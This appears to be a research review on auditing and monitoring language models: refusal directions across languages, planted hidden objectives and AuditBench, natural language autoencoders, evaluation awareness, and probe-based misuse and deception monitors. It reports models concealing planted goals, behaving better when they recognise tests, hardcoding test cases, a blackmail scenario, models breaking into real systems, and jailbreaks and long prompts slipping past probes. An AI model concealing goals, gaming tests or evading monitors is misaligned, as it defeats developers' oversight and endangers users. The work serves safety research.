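Findings that hold only for inputs like those studied can be enough to reduce wrongful refusals, because developers can use recent requests to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and complies with harmful ones, then undo a change that makes things worse. The test for harmful compliance has to include jailbreaks, some of them newly designed against the repaired model.

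### Predicting refusal on new kinds of request

The clearest example of a refusal direction that transfers when refusal itself doesn't comes from comparing languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful prompts into 13 languages and found that a direction from English controlled refusal in all of them. But before any intervention, three models answered 57% to 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. Finding that the direction works in Yoruba therefore doesn't show that Yoruba speakers get the same protection as English speakers.

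Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between languages to how well models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The models have a mechanism for refusing, but harmful prompts in some languages activate it only weakly.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to three more languages, using Qwen2.5 14B. The separation score in the table measures how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two groups, with a maximum of 1.

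| Language | Harmful prompts answered | The same, with the English direction added | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | not reported | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Adding the English direction nearly eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian but left more than 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions derived from Bashkir and Tajik prompts didn't reliably control refusal in any language. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, the share of harmful Bashkir prompts the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, whereas removing a direction that controls refusal should raise it.

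Ranking the languages by separation gives almost the same order as ranking them by harmful answers, so developers might be able to use a measure of the model's internals to find where refusal is weak. The pattern comes from only five languages in one model. Computing the score also requires harmful prompts in the language, and a developer who has those can simply run the model and count the refusals.

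Reasoning adds another source of error. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal while models reasoned about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the signal stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the end. A prediction based on the middle of the reasoning would have been wrong for the poorly aligned models, which most needed checking. Reblitz-Richardson similarly found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could lead the model to refuse or stop it from refusing.

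There is little evidence on long conversations. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), an internal refusal signal fired on 93.0% of harmful requests when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed one harmless exchange on a related topic, which suggests that the signal holds up over two turns. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that four models became more likely to refuse harmless prompts over 20 turns, apparently because small deviations in earlier replies accumulated in the context.

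Refusal rates show no simple trend in tasks where a model uses tools, either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models refused harmful tasks in a single turn and over many turns. The rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average across eight models, but four models refused more over many turns and four refused less. The two tests also used different prompt formats and tools, so the number of turns may not explain the difference.

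None of these studies used a model's internals to predict its refusal rate on a new kind of request before testing it on such requests. Until researchers make such predictions and they prove accurate, developers who want to know whether a model still refuses in Tajik, or after 50 turns of conversation, have to test it under those conditions.

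## Auditing a model for hidden goals before release

Before releasing a model, developers search it for problems that ordinary tests missed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. Hidden goals are the hardest to find. A model may deny having one when asked, so auditors also try unusual prompts, search the training data and examine the model's activations.

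One confirmed instance is enough to show that a model has a hidden goal. If the audit finds nothing, the developer would like to claim that no hidden goal will affect anything the model does after release, but a clean audit is weak evidence for that.

### What a thousand clean runs rule out

Suppose auditors draw n runs at random from the uses they expect and see no misbehavior. If the model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

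(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

An audit with 1,000 clean runs puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of misbehavior. If people use the model 10 million times, it could misbehave 30,000 times without contradicting the audit. To lower that limit to one expected case, auditors would need about 30 million clean runs and a reliable way to recognize misbehavior in any of them.

The audit sets no limit on how the model might behave on inputs unlike those sampled. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior in their test models that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Conversations with other people would not expose this behavior, no matter how many were sampled.

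A claim that a model never did something can be wrong even when every run is on record. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during security tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran a broad scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Auditing a model before release is harder, because most of the runs that matter to the auditors haven't happened yet.

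Interpretability might avoid the sampling problem. If a goal leaves a trace in the activations even when the model isn't acting on it, auditors could find it with ordinary prompts, without having to guess what triggers it. Researchers have tested this on models with goals they had planted.

### An auditing game with a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group plants a secret in a model and another group, which doesn't know the secret, looks for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including where the reward model was wrong. (A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during training.)

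Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained to have the objective. Its training text included synthetic documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, some harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and some harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

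Three of the four human teams detected the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Access to the training data was crucial to their success. AI agents that later played the same game often searched the data for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. The teams' success therefore shows that auditors can find a hidden objective when documents in the training data give it away. If a model developed a goal by itself, its training data might contain no such documents.

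Interpretability tools also benefited from the documents. In an earlier automated version of the game, by Bricken and colleagues, AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented paper. The auditors needed a finding about only one model, but their tool did not work beyond the kind of data it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the same data as the model may be little more than a complicated way to search that data.

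### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) were an attempt to read such information without knowing in advance what to look for. An NLA uses two copies of the model, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation.

In each training step, the researchers run the original model on a piece of text and record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in a place where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training then changes both models to reduce the squared distance between the two vectors:

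error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the correct answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to a smaller error become more likely. Researchers score the reconstructions by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

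This error measures only how well the reconstructor recovers the activation, so it can be low even when the description is false or unreadable. Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense because they have never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking" about as it read a text. They acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

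The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, because a false statement also keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated.

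### What NLAs added to the audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the Marks game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original game. To win, its report had to show that the audited model had learned that its odd preferences were documented flaws of reward models. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained on generic text that did not include the invented paper.

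Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the original training data. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations behind the reply. Some of those descriptions labeled the behavior as a known bias of reward models.

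A success rate of 15% can be enough for an existence claim. If each audit were an independent attempt, 20 audits would include at least one success about 92% to 96% of the time. Someone would still need independent checks to recognize the right report among the 20. The attempts may also share a flaw that makes all of them fail. For example, NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model picked up reward-model bias, but NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned individual preferences. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to try, but auditors of a new model might not.

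The result is also only a partial test of whether an NLA generalizes beyond its training text. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. Auditors of a real model would also start from a copy, so they would have the same advantage. NLAs mainly helped the auditor connect a preference it had already seen to the underlying motive, and did little to help it find more of the individual preferences.

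In real audits, NLAs have produced leads that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, and suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They found such examples in the training data, so the explanation no longer depended on the NLA being right.

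### Details that NLAs invent

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about details, and that statements repeated at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

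These tests covered only statements about the text itself, which anyone can check against the original. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning, and has nothing to check those statements against. The same rules of thumb may work for statements about reasoning, but the experiments don't establish that.

When auditors try to rule out a hidden goal, the NLA's omissions matter more than its fabrications. It leaves 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some information may also be hard for a model to put into words, such as the cue that triggers a planted behavior (a backdoor). Because the NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, reading the activation at every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which are common in real audits. Auditors who read a sample of activations and find nothing alarming have learned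 little about the rest.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Testing on a single planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behavior in some models with documents that describe it and in others with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used examples of answers that didn't confess, and the stricter version also penalized confessions.

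An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. With these tools, the auditor succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the audited model continued plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it continued a reply from given opening words. Without the helper model, the same methods did no better than conversation.

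Tools that read or changed the activations did worse than these, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behavior planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success, compared with conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
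| Demonstrations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

White-box tools helped auditors with the models in the top row, but no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points with the models in the bottom row. The benefit seen in the top row therefore doesn't carry over even to other versions of the same model with the same planted behaviors.

The auditor was partly responsible for the low scores. In a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering the models toward honesty made them claim misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads. A more capable auditor might learn more with the same tools, so the activations may contain more useful information than the low scores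 suggest.

A black-box method can ease the sampling problem, as it did for the behavior aimed at Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behavior. But when the helper-based tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then knew which inputs to try, and it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

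Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can measure how well auditors support existence claims but not how often they would wrongly report a hidden behavior in a clean model. That error rate matters when an auditor gets ten guesses, since a list of ten suspicions about a clean model would also look like a finding.

### Whether planted goals resemble goals that arise by themselves

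These results can be used to judge audits of released models only if findings about planted goals also hold for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that this is a safe assumption. They trained their models narrowly on each behavior, which tends to change a small and readable part of a model's representations. Goals that emerge gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, and the researchers don't know which group is most like a future frontier model.

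Black-box methods may also look better on planted goals than they would on natural ones. Companies train how a released model presents itself far more heavily than researchers do for a test model. Techniques that get a test model to reveal its goal might therefore fail on a released one, while the released model's activations might still be informative. AuditBench tests this only partially. For models that had learned from demonstrations, stricter training against confession removed most of the advantage of the helper-based methods. But the white-box tools also did worse on those models, so this is not yet evidence that they work when black-box methods fail.

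In 2026, Anthropic's audits missed failures that didn't involve hidden goals. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The models had read evidence selectively and continued with the task regardless of the harm. Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond the assigned task or trying to evade oversight, so auditors who had practiced only on planted secrets would have been looking for a different problem.

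However, the audits had found milder versions of both faults. Before the incidents, Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview searching for a user's credentials through low-level access to running processes, and Claude Fable 5 rationalizing price-fixing in a business simulation. The audits therefore correctly established that the faults existed, but underestimated how severe they could become in a situation the tests had left out. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of a model's behavior after release.

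*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes an earlier case with a similar pattern. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a new 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider use of it as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviors appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long runs with network access were among Anthropic's biggest worries, and they were hard to test in 24 hours. IST concludes that evaluation before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control.

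### Models that recognize a test

If a model recognizes that it is being evaluated, an audit can be misleading no matter how many runs it includes, and auditors may not be able to detect this awareness by reading the model's reasoning.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

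Since nobody can observe what a model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such readings indirectly. They changed things that ought to make the model more or less suspicious and looked at whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. When they steered Opus 4.6 toward evaluation awareness, signs of awareness became more common on all six tests they tried, and steering away from it made them rarer. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed level, though several of the differences could be noise. The signs were also more common in tests than in ordinary use:

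| Source of the transcripts | Transcripts with signs of evaluation awareness in the NLA's text |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool | 4% |
| Conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, the model's output never mentioned its suspicion. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so 4% is a rough estimate of the method's false-alarm rate.

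The percentages are useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested. The researchers read the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Reading more tokens would probably raise the percentages. On the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it. A model can also recognize a well-known programming benchmark without suspecting that anyone is testing its safety.

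A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines an audit only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from 0% to about 8%, which suggests that the good behavior partly depended on recognizing the test. Subtracting the vector can push activations outside their normal range and may weaken something else, such as the model's general caution, so the 8% does not predict the rate in ordinary use. But it is a strong reason not to treat the original 0% as evidence that the model would behave well outside the tests.

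A narrow finding was enough for this purpose, because the vector had to work only on the audit's tests to cast doubt on the reassuring figure. Using the same vector to show that a model would behave well after release would require claiming that both the vector's effect and the model's behavior carry over to inputs outside the audit.

Newer models make the problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same were true in an audit with 1,000 clean runs, and the model behaved differently whenever it considered this possibility, auditors would have only 40 runs showing how it behaves otherwise. The upper bound on misbehavior in those conditions would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. This calculation is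 pessimistic, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it is in one or acting on the thought. To know how pessimistic, auditors would have to find out how considering the possibility affects the model's behavior.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

Black-box methods have a real weakness in audits, because a deceptive model can write whatever its auditors hope to read. A common argument for using interpretability is that activations would be much harder to fake. That would not be enough to make interpretability reliable, because its tools have gaps even when the model hasn't learned to evade them. Models represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap and are hard to separate. A hidden goal could also lie in the part of the activations that the tools leave unexplained, so even an auditor who understood 99% of a model would need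 some reason to believe that the remaining 1% was harmless.

Auditors using black-box methods can do more than ask a model about its goals. They can put the same question to many copies of the model and look for contradictions, or edit its chain of thought so that it appears to have concluded that no test is taking place. Black-box methods are no better than white-box methods at proving that a model has no hidden goals, but they were more successful on AuditBench.

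One answer to such doubts is that an audit only has to add evidence. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit would find it with probability d if it exists. If the audit never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d)

With d at 58%, the success rate of the best tool on AuditBench, the chance falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With d at 22%, the average for the hardest group of models, it falls only to about 8%. Adding a white-box tool that catches a fifth of the goals the best tool misses would lower the chance from 4.5% to 3.6%. That is a worthwhile gain, but a second tool that fails on the same models as the first would add nothing.

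This answer seems right for a developer comparing two models or deciding how closely to watch a new one. It is less helpful for showing that a model is safe to release, because the figures for d come from planted goals and the starting 10% is a guess.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. It gives four supporting arguments, based on Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models, the way Anthropic trained them, experience with earlier models, and experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. For severe misalignment that depends on context, the report argues only that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is absent. This fits the limits of sampling, since auditors have a good chance of finding a problem that appears almost everywhere but may never find one that needs a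 rare trigger. Anthropic also acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

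Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. A developer can defend a release on this basis without showing that the model has no hidden goal, since a model that can't do catastrophic harm is tolerable whatever its goals are. But this defense gets weaker as models become more capable, and the developer then has to rely more on safeguards and on audits that can't yet support the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

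## Monitoring a model in deployment

A monitor runs alongside a released model and flags conversations or actions, which the developer can block or send to a person for review. Some monitors look for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Others look for misalignment, meaning harm from the model's own conduct, such as lying to its user or breaking into a system without permission.

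The same kind of probe can monitor for misuse or deception, but developers know far more about how well it works against misuse. Experts can write and label harmful requests, and hired attackers supply new ones. When the inputs change over time, the developer can label recent examples and retrain the probe. Most examples of deception are staged by researchers, who tell a model to lie, or train it to, and then check whether a probe detects the lie. Nobody has a collection of cases in which a highly capable model deceived its developers to pursue a goal of its own.

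Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for deception both need findings that hold beyond the inputs studied. A misuse monitor has to work on longer documents and on requests that attackers have rewritten, and a deception monitor has to work on lies that researchers did not stage. For either use, a developer can rely on a probe without knowing what its direction represents, as long as it flags the right conversations and raises few enough false alarms. But the developer needs evidence about the probe's error rates on the inputs it will receive in deployment.

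### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest:

real cases flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Reviewers would read about 112 flagged conversations for every real case, even though the monitor leaves 99.9% of harmless conversations unflagged. In a second scenario, the inputs shift, detection falls to 60%, and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.5%.

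| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Real cases missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 50,000 |
| Flags per real case | 112 | 834 |

Reviewers have to read more flags per real case mostly because of the extra false alarms. They would read 557 if only false alarms had risen, compared with 168 if only detection had fallen. With enough staff for 10,000 reviews, the developer could check a random fifth of the flags and find about 12 of the 100 harmful conversations. It could also raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but the monitor would then catch fewer than 60 of those conversations.

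The developer would at least notice a fivefold rise in flags, but a fall in detection is much harder to see. If detection dropped to 60% and false alarms stayed the same, the monitor would miss 30 more harmful inputs, but total flags would only fall from about 10,090 to 10,060, which would look like normal daily variation. To discover the drop, the developer has to run the monitor on new inputs already known to be harmful.

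### Which shifts broke Google's misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues ran this kind of test on their probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and held back long prompts and jailbreaks for the test. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed and, in the last column, the share of long harmless prompts it wrongly flagged.

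| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Newly rewritten attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
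| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the request | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Prompt length hurt detection the most. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length a harmful request hardly changes an average taken over the whole prompt. The linear probe missed almost every long attack but also raised fewer false alarms on long prompts than on short ones, so a developer who tracked only the number of flags would not have noticed the problem.

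The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, is prone to false alarms on long inputs. At the threshold used in the main comparison, however, it raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed attacks instead. In both cases, the threshold that worked for short prompts did not work for long ones.

The redesigned probe slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest result as its score. A harmful passage then counts the same however much harmless text surrounds it. But longer texts have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, a 500-token prompt would set off a false alarm about 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. One design that used the highest single-token score caught every long attack but also flagged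 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over a short window smooths out some of these chance high scores.

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the redesign, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The developer could use either method because someone had identified the shift and built examples of it.

The redesign helped less with the other shifts. The new probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations, so adding a type of input to the studied distribution doesn't guarantee good performance on it. The probe also missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had newly rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many, which suggests that the activations were not the only problem and that a slower reading of the text can catch some attacks that a probe misses.

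The researchers trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on a separate validation set. On the shifted test data, a different run often did much better than the one they kept. As with the parenthesis models, scores on one set of inputs imperfectly predicted performance on another. Choosing a better design improved the Gemini probes far more than choosing among runs did.

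When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are so rare. In the example of 10 million conversations, raising the false alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points adds 10,000 flags, while raising the detection rate by the same amount catches an average of 0.1 more real cases. The ten-to-one weighting is much smaller than this difference, but a missed attack can also do much more harm than an unnecessary review.

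The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed 8% of requests to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Google used these findings in the probes it has since deployed in Gemini.

### Anthropic's probe as a first stage

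Anthropic tested a similar arrangement for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

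final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but each training label covers a whole exchange. An exchange that becomes harmful may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a probe that learned to flag those paragraphs would also flag similar ones in harmless exchanges. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and focused training on the places where the probe scored harm as most likely. In their tests, the probe let the fewest attacks through when they used both changes.

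The result was compared with three earlier systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
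| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the last row is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, attackers would have found three or four, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck. The difference between the last row and the two above it is too small to mean much.

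These tests are still a better guide to worst-case behavior than an average over ordinary traffic, because people spent about 1,700 hours looking for inputs that would make the system fail. None of them found a single method that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

The refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. At these rates, 10 million conversations would lead to about 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the conversations were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. A developer may accept that for weapons questions, because a wrongly refused user can rephrase and nobody has to read 5,000 transcripts.

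Averaging a probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers, because the probe and the classifier shared fewer mistakes than the two classifiers did. The attacks came from people whose work the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the comparison is a modest test of transfer to new attackers.

However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The comparison also excluded anything longer than 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't cover the shift that broke Google's simpler probes. That shift would matter here because an exchange the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second stage. If the probe missed 99% of attacks in some new format, the whole system would miss at least 99% of them.

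### Probes that learn the wording of harmful requests

A probe may separate harmful from harmless requests without responding to harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests mainly learned how instructions are phrased and which words tend to appear in harmful requests. The researchers tested this by removing the harmful content from requests while keeping their form. In one group of tests, accuracy fell from at least 99% on the originals to between 18% and 37% on the harmless versions, because the probes still classified most of them as malicious.

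A probe like this can be useful while harmful requests keep their usual wording, but detection falls if the wording changes. The probe is also less useful if it flags students and security staff who use the same words. Training on harmless requests that look harmful can reduce these false alarms. Kramár and colleagues included such requests in training, for instance questions about how a well-known data breach happened, and their redesigned probe flagged 6.7% of new harmless requests of this kind, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe had therefore learned more than the vocabulary of cybersecurity, although 6.7% would still be a high rate for a service that security professionals use all day.

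Some researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make probes more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can learn weak correlations that happen to hold in the training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features is less likely to learn such correlations, particularly if one of the features represents harmful requests.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in a 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained ordinary probes and SAE probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested both on jailbreaks absent from the training data. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. The team became less confident in its original argument and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

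Other tests support this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods did about as well as SAEs on several tasks for which SAEs had seemed promising, including finding accidental correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports that SAE probes do not consistently beat the alternatives in difficult conditions. It adds that an SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its value for such tasks, so building SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately may not help.

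These results weaken the idea that a monitor generalizes better if people can understand its parts. Those parts may have gaps, such as a feature for harmful requests that fails to activate on many of them, and an ordinary probe can use information that the features leave out. The results concern the SAEs of the time, though, and don't rule out that interpretable features could help a monitor.

The near-perfect score on new jailbreaks contrasts with the Gemini tests, where the averaging probe missed 70.5% of known jailbreaks. The two studies used different data and kinds of harm, so their results don't contradict each other. They do show why anyone claiming that a method "works out of distribution" needs to specify the distribution.

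### Detecting lies that researchers staged

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They recorded a model's activations as it processed true and false statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then fitted a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. They reported that the probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

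In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the released code set that threshold. The method scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be based on these averages, but the code based it on individual tokens pooled from all the responses. With the threshold corrected and the probe unchanged, detection on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

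Other researchers have reported good results on staged lies. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded the difference between deceptive and honest arguments. A probe could therefore succeed on its training examples by using a direction that is of little use for detecting other kinds of lie.

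*Liars' Bench*, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), tests that possibility with several kinds of lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of them: denying knowledge of an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose, choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions, and contradicting the model's established description of itself. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors which had worked on other staged lies performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

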